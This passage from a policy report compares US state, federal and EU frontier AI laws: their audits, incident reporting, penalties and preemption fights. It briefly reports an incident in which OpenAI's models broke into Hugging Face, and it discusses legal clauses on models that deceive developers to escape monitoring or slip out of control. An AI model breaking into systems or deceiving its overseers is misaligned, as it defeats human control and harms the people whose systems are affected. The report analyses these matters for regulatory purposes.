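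The loss of the $10 million fine matters most for deliberate decisions. If ignoring its own safety plan would save a developer $5 million, a guaranteed fine of $10 million would deter it, but one of $1 million would not. SB 1047's penalties would have increased with the cost of the computing used to train the model. A first offence could have cost $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing, and $100 million for one that took $1 billion. Those penalties would have applied to harm or imminent danger, whereas SB 53 punishes a developer that fails to publish, report or keep its commitments. Such failures are much easier to prove in court, which makes up for some of the difference in the size of the fines.

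### Objections in July, amendments in September

A researcher can compare dated objections to SB 53 with successive drafts of the bill. The July analysis reprints the opponents' letters, and the September analysis lists 13 changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

Several changes to the bill closely match objections in the letter from the Chamber of Commerce and its allies. They objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is covered, and suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee would do more to keep the definition current. Legislators replaced the power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The coalition complained that the bill counted harm from a "scheme" or "course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and the final text mentions only a single incident. It wanted exclusions for publicly available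 information and for models that contributed nothing material to the harm, and the law includes both. It also disliked having to describe safety procedures "in specific detail", and legislators removed that phrase.

In its letter, the coalition opposed calling contractors "employees" because it feared confusion in employment law, but it proposed a new term, "covered person", that would protect both groups. Legislators went further than the coalition had asked, and the September text protects only employees. As the committee noted, this law therefore does not protect outside testers and auditors, although they are among the people most likely to discover a problem.

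On size thresholds, the coalition argued that the law should depend on a model's risk and cover small developers too. Legislators did roughly the opposite, exempting more small developers from the main duties. The R Street Institute suspects large companies of wanting rules that burden their rivals, and the coalition's letter is the best evidence for that in California's record. But the letter also quoted Newsom's veto message on this point, which is a good tactic for anyone who wants changes to a bill, whether or not they care about small developers.

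The removal of the audits was the most important cut and is the least documented. No letter reprinted in July contains an objection to the audits, because the committee added them at that hearing. The September analysis attributes their removal to opponents' concerns without identifying the opponents or their concerns.

### Dilution or compromise

There is a strong case that the bill was diluted. Organised opponents asked for specific changes and got many of them within two months. The amended text was published at the end of the first week of September and the Senate gave final approval on 13 September, so campaigners had about a week to react. The committee warned that its list of supporters and opponents might already be out of date. Few voters could have followed any of this. The changes to audits and contractors' protection come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for weak capture,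 because they removed outside scrutiny that the state's own experts had praised.

People who defend the amendments as a compromise can point to SB 1047, which included audits, a state board and heavy penalties, and was vetoed. If a sponsor thinks the reduced bill is certain to be signed and worth 70 per cent as much as the July version, holding out for the July version makes sense only if its chance of becoming law is above 70 per cent. That would have been optimistic after the previous year's veto. The sponsoring groups continued to back the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it, praising its use of disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

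If the cuts helped the bill become law, it was most likely by making the governor more willing to sign it. Votes in the legislature were probably not the main difficulty, since both chambers had passed the much stricter SB 1047. Even after the cuts, the Chamber of Commerce and its main allies still wanted further amendments in September, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed outright.

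This makes the compromise reading convincing for some changes and weak for others. Newsom could easily have objected to letting the Attorney General rewrite the law's coverage every year, or to definitions that covered ordinary crime. It would have been awkward for him to veto a bill over an audit that was four years away and followed his own panel's advice. Dropping the audit looks more like a concession Wiener could have avoided, although only the people in the negotiations know what Newsom's staff asked for.

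### Two forecasts

SB 53 fits well with the first forecast, that legislators would cut scope and enforcement more than principles. Most of the 13 changes concern who is covered, what counts, who checks compliance or the penalties for violations, and none abandons an aim of the bill. But the principles were softened somewhat. In July the bill's findings referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the signed law says only that "there is concern".

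The committee's July amendments fit the public-choice forecast less well than the September ones do. With no disaster to prompt it, the committee added audits, a scale of penalties and a 24-hour deadline, all in clauses that hardly any voter would read. It also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50, and that change survived.

The second forecast was that the surviving duties would match what large firms already do. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar ones. The act's findings describe published safety plans as an industry best practice. Most of what would have been new and unwelcome was cut, including the audits, the public reports on internal models and the warnings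 about crossed thresholds.

A law that copies existing practice can still be useful. Anthropic argued that companies under competitive pressure might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and a developer that breaks its published plan now risks a fine. But the law lets a developer rewrite the plan at any time, even to promise less, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Some duties are also new to most developers, who must give the state quarterly summaries on internal models and set up an anonymous channel for staff warnings, with monthly updates to whoever raised the concern. These duties cost much less than an outside audit, so they are only mild evidence against the forecast.

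### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In its first year, outsiders could check whether a large developer had published a safety plan and a report on each new model, but not much else. Incident reports, staff warnings and the summaries on internal models are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals from January 2027. Until then, a lack of fines could mean either that companies were complying or that nobody had noticed a violation.

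The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how a company's duty to report depends on the law's definition of an incident. Most people would call the break-in a loss of control, but the signed law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have concluded that no report was due. They would have had a much weaker argument under the July 2025 version, which also counted loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property. OpenAI confirmed the break-in publicly, but a reporting law is meant for companies that would not disclose an incident voluntarily.

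In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills related to independent checking, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 was the work of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had put audits into SB 53. In July 2025 her committee listed it among proposals for AI audits or for a framework to support them. Whether the new laws repair SB 53 depends on whether they require audits or only support them. The clause deleted from SB 53 required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, open its records to that auditor and let a summary reach the Attorney General. A framework that recognises or supervises auditors would address the complaint that too few qualified ones exist, which was the stated reason for waiting until 2030, but it would not require frontier developers to give auditors access. If California gains credible auditors before it requires developers to use them, the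 best argument for leaving the requirement out of SB 53 will no longer apply, and legislators could restore the clause with an earlier date.

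## New York, Illinois, Utah and Congress

Three more states took up frontier AI bills around the time of SB 53. New York's governor signed a bill on condition that legislators rewrite it, Illinois kept the kind of audit requirement that California had dropped, and Utah's bill died after the White House objected to it. Meanwhile, Congress argued over whether states should be allowed to pass such laws.

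### New York's law and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the original with the later version. The original applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. They had to publish a safety protocol, and could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

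The ban on unreasonably risky releases was the most demanding part. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban, which SB 53 left out.

Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only if the legislature amended it the following year, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. In her signing memorandum she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had first proposed a complete rewrite, and that legislative leaders won some stronger terms after a stalemate. She signed the act in December 2025 and its replacement on 27 March 2026. The replacement repeals the entire original article and inserts a new one, according to the New York State Senate's text.

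The new article drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul's complaint about specificity could justify dropping the ban, since nobody can know in advance what a court would call unreasonable. But it can't justify the lower fines, because a $10 million limit is as specific as a $1 million one. A wish to match California is a better explanation for the lower fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Hochul wanted a flat $1 million, which is SB 53's limit.

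Legislators narrowed the coverage too. The main duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California. The original act would have covered a start-up that had spent $2 billion training frontier models and sold nothing, but most of the new one would not apply to it. The original also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a frontier one. The new article covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a distilled model could have much of a frontier model's ability and still fall outside the law.

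The final law contains neither an audit requirement nor whistleblower protection, but Hochul may not be responsible for the lack of audits. Cooley reports that the act she signed in December required a yearly independent audit and that the March 2026 replacement dropped it. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which checks the law against a memo by its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, says that legislators had removed the audits in an earlier amendment. MultiState's account is more specific and probably right, which would mean the legislature dropped the audits before the governor began to bargain. Cooley also says that the replacement removed whistleblower protection, and may be describing an earlier draft there too.

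In some respects the replacement is stricter than the original. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. It keeps the original's 72-hour limit for reporting a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and adds a 24-hour limit for imminent risks of death or serious injury. It also lowers the harm threshold from 100 people to just over 50.

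A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Large developers can't operate a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement with this office and contribute to its costs. This is a narrower version of the registry that Hadfield proposed, because the statement covers a company's owners and contacts rather than how it built its models. The office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements. It could use this power to restore some of what legislators bargained away, or to address subjects they never discussed, as Dean Ball would predict. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody knows yet which it will do.

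In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews links the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Most of the changes did move towards what the industry wanted, but a critic would need to match companies' requests with the new wording to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. The sponsors also had some bargaining power. New York's reporting deadline and fine for repeat offences are stricter than those in the California text Hochul wanted to copy.

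### Illinois and Utah

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill requires annual independent audits from 2028. Eight months earlier, California had dropped its own audit clause, which was due to start in 2030.

It is hard to establish why the audits survived, and three explanations fit the dates. Large developers already had to publish safety plans in California and would soon have to in New York, so a third law with the same duties would have changed little, and audits were an obvious addition. National debate about AI had also shifted in April, after Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking ability. Finally, companies may not have fought very hard because they expected Congress to override the audits before 2028. Choosing between these explanations would require successive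 drafts and dated objections like those that exist for California. The 2028 start date also gives opponents time to seek an amendment.

Utah's HB 286 stayed closer to SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. The bill also gave whistleblowers a right to sue and required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and might foreseeably be used by minors.

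Representative Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, got it through a House committee unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. In Stigler's theory the pressure comes from an industry, but here it came from the legislators' own party in Washington. Companies may have asked for the letter, but the letter alone doesn't show that. The bill's failure suggests that a unanimous committee vote is weak evidence of support, as was the California Senate's unanimous vote for an early version of SB 53.

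In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not end his career. But few of those voters are likely to have read HB 286, and he was also known for a law that lets people move their data between social media services. His win is about as poor a guide to what voters think of frontier AI bills as Alex Bores's defeat in New York.

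*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. Utah lawmakers are considering whether the new version should require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest if companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Attempts to override state laws

An industry that dislikes state bills can fight them one at a time or ask Congress to block them all. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies still had to deal with those laws, though few concerned frontier models.

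In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That count exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since senators have little reason to keep defending a provision that has clearly lost. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, voted to remove the moratorium but was soon promoting preemption again.

Supporters next tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise abandoned the attempt in December 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Bernie Sanders and Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon. They agree on little else, but none wanted Congress to block state laws without replacing them with a strong federal law. Transformer predicted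 that the industry would have to offer more next time, and the House proposals of 2026 did pair preemption with federal safety duties.

In the meantime, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

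But threats can work without a court ruling. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new version removes important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators may have wanted changes anyway, so the rewrite can't be attributed entirely to the lawsuits.

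### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models but still let them regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months. The preemption, the transparency rules and the audits would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

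The draft might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill, so its two authors split it into 11, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House Science Committee approved the ones it received in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Splitting the draft gave each part a shorter path but let research and education measures move ahead without the safety rules, which went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill on 23 July with two more members from each party (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

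The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

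The spending test covers some companies that a high revenue limit would miss. A start-up that spent $2 billion and sold nothing would not have to hire an auditor until its revenue averaged about $17 million a year.

The auditor would check whether a developer followed its own plan, as in the clause that California deleted. The verifier would judge whether the plan and the precautions are good enough, which is much closer to the outside assessment that Newsom's working group called essential. The verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first.

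The FRONTIER Act would accept a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. If the verifier values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model passes. Many voters would refuse that gamble. In Hadfield and Clark's version of private verification, elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable and private firms only check compliance. The bill would leave much of that decision to the private firms, unless the Commerce Department set stricter limits by regulation.

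Developers would still pay their own verifiers. The Commerce Department would license verifiers, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licence of a firm that passed unsafe models. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would mainly risk its licence. Developers would have to hire a verifier only after the department had licensed one with room for a client, so the duty would never take effect if no suitable firm applied.

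Another clause lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better algorithms made a lower computing threshold necessary, officials would have to ask Congress for it.

The penalties are much heavier than California's. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million. SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop building, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No enacted state frontier law gives officials this power. If the developer disobeyed, the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day.

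The same section bars every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. The official with the power to stop a model serves at the president's pleasure, and the FRONTIER Act does not create the independent agency that Callander wanted.

In exchange for these duties, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. Lawyers could argue for years about the word "new", since a state might claim that it excludes laws already in force. Unlike the June draft's preemption, this clause has no expiry date.

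The preemption also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It shields anyone who builds an AI model, but the duties start at 10^26 training operations. A state could not make the developer of a small biology model disclose catastrophic risks, and the federal law would not require the disclosure either. One of Newsom's main reasons for vetoing SB 1047 was that it, too, left out small specialised models.

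The bill would let states keep their power to protect minors from AI. This fits the forecast that politicians prioritise visible harms, since the bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk but not those on children. There is also a more innocent reason, which is that the bill sets federal rules on catastrophic risk but none on child safety, so overriding state child-safety laws would have left nothing in their place.

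Safety advocates disagreed about whether the bargain was worth it. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, called the FRONTIER Act the most complete federal framework yet for outside checks on frontier AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill overrides state laws on fewer subjects, which weakens his criticism somewhat, but it also makes the preemption permanent, which strengthens it.

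### A voluntary accord and a new majority

On 29 September 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Having agreed to an outside auditor, the companies will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable. But they can also cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, as they have done with their voluntary safety plans.

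The Democrats' victory in November changed the bargaining over preemption. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the July clause with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

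Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter, and the answer can depend on the violation. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million, while the July bill allows $1 million a day. New York's fine is higher for a two-day violation, but the federal fine is ten times as high for one that lasts a month. A floor also gives companies much less in return for accepting federal duties, because states could still add different rules on top of it. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, told the panel Keith covered that the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". With a floor, his members might end up with both federal duties and a patchwork of state rules.

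Trahan's revision would bring the bill closer to what safety advocates want, but might make it harder to pass. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They would need four Republican senators to pass a law and, if Trump vetoed it, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. Losing Obernolte's support would make both harder. Since bills lapse when a Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January.

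House Democrats are also competing with one another. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. James Q. Wilson found a similar concern for autonomy in agency heads. A special committee could consider a bill like the June draft as a whole, whereas the existing committees would divide it up again. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. The caucus has no power over legislation, so committee chairs have little reason to oppose it.

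### How copying spreads advice and cuts

| Text | Whom it covers | Main duties | Outside checks | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Developers with over $100 million in compute spending | Safety protocol; no unreasonably risky releases; incident reports in 72 hours | Probably none | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety plan; incident reports in 72 or 24 hours; quarterly summaries; disclosure statement | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
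| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Transparency and accountability | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No figure confirmed | Passed in May 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties from $500 million in revenue | Safety and child protection plans; incident reports in 15 days | None reported | No figure confirmed | Withdrawn; due back in 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety plan; risk disclosure before release | Licensed auditors every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Split into 11 bills |
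| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Safety plan; incident reports in 72 hours; obedience to emergency orders | Annual audit; licensed verifiers for the largest | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | In committee |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | No full text yet | Wider incident reporting; disclosure of recursive self-improvement | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | No full text yet | Outline only |
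| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls; board committee | Outside auditor | None | Signed; voluntary |

Three of these texts use the figure of $500 million in revenue, which came from a single bargain, the late amendments to SB 53. Opponents therefore needed to win the argument only once. The texts adopted the figure without the California working group's warning against judging developers by their size.

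Copying also spread some improvements. New York and both federal bills took up the lower casualty threshold that California's Assembly committee had written into SB 53. Drafters can also add to what they copy. The FRONTIER Act uses New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement, and its annual audit closely resembles the one California deleted. A clause that one legislature cuts can therefore serve as a draft for another, especially if the same campaign groups advise both.

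Legislators have good reasons to copy an existing state law. Copying saves staff time, a governor has already scrutinised and accepted the text, and companies can comply with several laws using one set of procedures. Cooley thinks a single compliance programme could work for California and New York, with some adjustments.

However, states that copy a bill also copy its mistakes. Suppose that any legislature writing its own bill has a 30 per cent chance of dropping audits. If five states draft independently, the chance that all five drop them is about 0.2 per cent. If four of them copy the first, the chance is 30 per cent. Five states with the same rule are weaker evidence that the rule is sensible if four of them copied it, because only one legislature has really considered the question. Expert panels that share members raise the same problem.

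### Whether the incidents opened a policy window

The AI security incidents of 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, are a chance to test Kingdon's idea that a shock can open a policy window. The test depends on dates, because an incident can only have caused clauses that legislators wrote after it.

The weakest laws came first. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, Hochul settled New York's terms that December, and the White House attacked Utah's bill in February. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking ability. He sees the shift most clearly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks. Illinois passed its audit requirement in May, and the June draft, with audits every six months, followed. Legislators usually prepare bills for months, so the April announcement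 may have helped pass existing clauses rather than inspired them.

The July break-in can't explain the audits or the daily fines, because both were already in the June draft. The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, so its drafters had little time to respond to the break-in. But OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Act didn't cover it, because the bill requires a report whenever a developer loses control of a frontier model or someone gains unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. SB 53 requires a report of either event only if it causes death or bodily injury.

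After July, the proposals matched the incidents more closely. Crowell & Moring list bills that would make developers or operators of AI agents liable for hacking, set security standards for agents, and require companies to be able to shut their systems down. SB 1047 would also have required a shutdown capability. Saxena reports that in September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Trahan's November outline would widen incident reporting further.

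The incidents probably helped, but an election was also approaching, voters were angry about data centres, and Democrats expected to gain seats. Any of these could have produced bolder proposals. The proposals' focus on agents and hacking is the best evidence that the incidents mattered, because a legislator who only wanted to please opponents of data centres would have had no reason to write a bill about shutting down software.

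The record from Congress counts against the forecast that delaying regulation strengthens the industry. In 2025 the industry's allies wanted ten years without state AI laws and offered no federal safety duties in return. By July 2026 the leading House bill included audits, verifiers and emergency orders, and by November its Democratic author wanted to let stricter state laws stand. AI companies grew enormously over the same period. Callander could reply that proposals are easy to make, and that a powerful industry shows its strength by stopping them before they become law.

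Congress had passed none of these measures by early December 2026, five months after the break-in. At the panel on 1 December, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, did not expect one either. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. If they are right, New York's law will take effect before any federal law replaces it, and Congress will then have about another year in which it could stop Illinois's audits before they begin.

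## The European Union: independent experts as drafters

In the European Union, outside experts wrote much of the working text, whereas California's panel advised on a bill that other people wrote. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the developers of the most capable models a few broadly worded duties. Thirteen independent experts then drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out in detail how a company can meet those duties. If expert advice is lost mainly when politicians and their staff rewrite it, much more of it should have survived here.

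### How the Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, first planned to regulate AI according to how it is used. Its 2021 proposal treated software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but put almost no duties on the developer of the general-purpose model such software might run on. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted to put duties on those developers too.

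By autumn 2023 the Parliament and the national governments were making progress towards a deal. But at a technical meeting on 9 November, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), some governments opposed any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Germany, France and Italy proposed an alternative in a joint paper. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) quotes the paper's central demand, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that companies would at first have faced no sanctions. Strict rules would still have covered risky applications. In an example from Fortune (2023), they would have applied to the ChatGPT app but not to GPT-4, the model behind it.

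Taylor Wessing attributes this U-turn to pressure from national AI companies, naming Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. Both had good connections. SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led Mistral's lobbying. But France and Germany also wanted a European rival to OpenAI for their own reasons, so the companies may have been helping governments that already agreed with them, as in Hall and Deardorff's theory. AI experts also lobbied, warning the German government on 28 November of a "weakened or failed AI Act" if legislators dropped foundation models (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

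The negotiators compromised in December. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU's three biggest countries had wanted codes and no binding rules for models. They got the codes, but a company that ignores a code must still obey the Act, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. This was a better result for the experts than Stigler would have predicted.

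### The chairs and the separate workshops

In September 2024 the Commission appointed the 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, published in its final form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake each chaired a group. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, so the chapter and that report are not independent of each other. His views on the danger were well known, so by choosing him the Commission had partly taken a side in the experts' disagreement before drafting began.

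About 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and other bodies could comment on the drafts. Model providers also had separate workshops, including one on 23 October 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. They had planned to finish in the spring but delivered the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect.

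### What changed between the drafts

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every developer must assess | Six in the first draft | Four |
| Outside evaluation | Harder to avoid in the third draft than in the second | Compulsory before release, with two exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Apparently weaker protection in the third draft than in the first | Not retaliating is one example of a "healthy risk culture" |
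| Measurable targets | In the second draft, gone from the third | None |

DLA Piper (2024) lists six risks in the first draft: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The last two no longer have their own entries. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters argued that developers can't foresee every use of a general model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of rights. Human-rights groups called this a "downgrading". As a compromise, the final text requires developers to look for risks beyond the compulsory four, and it includes discrimination among the examples to consider. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a company could stop assessing discrimination on the grounds that older models discriminate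 too.

The definition of loss of control still partly covers automated research, because it includes models that create or improve other AI on their own. It may not cover a laboratory whose staff use a model to speed up supervised research.

The experts gave up much less on outside evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the third draft because it made it harder for developers to excuse themselves from such evaluation. Industry critics complained that the drafters wanted to give evaluators far more access than is normal, and asked the drafters to accept looser methods such as bug bounties. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints, mostly favors the evaluators. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, data on its inner workings where appropriate, and in most cases at least 20 working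 days for testing. These evaluators test the model itself, unlike the auditors in California's deleted clause.

One exception covers a model that is no more capable or dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model", even if no outsider ever evaluated that earlier model. This exception matters less for a new frontier model, because it normally outscores its predecessors. The other exception applies when a developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify itself to the Commission's AI Office.

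The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped measurable targets after strong industry criticism, and its drafters said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, had called the second draft's rules overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous. The sequence suggests influence, but the chairs described their changes in general terms and didn't attribute them to particular participants, so it is also impossible to say who wanted weaker whistleblower protection.

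The Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay". The code sets specific deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Unlike SB 53, the code requires a report when model weights are stolen even if nobody is hurt, because it counts the theft as a cybersecurity breach.

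### Who signed

Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out a strong incentive to sign. Officials will presume that a signatory that follows the code is complying with the Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. Under the code's own terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

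Companies' earlier complaints did not reliably predict whether they would sign the code. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company had called the code unworkable, and that in early July Mistral joined more than 45 companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. Google and Mistral signed within weeks. xAI's choice suggests that it found the duties on catastrophic risk easier to accept than those on copyright.

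### The complaint about access

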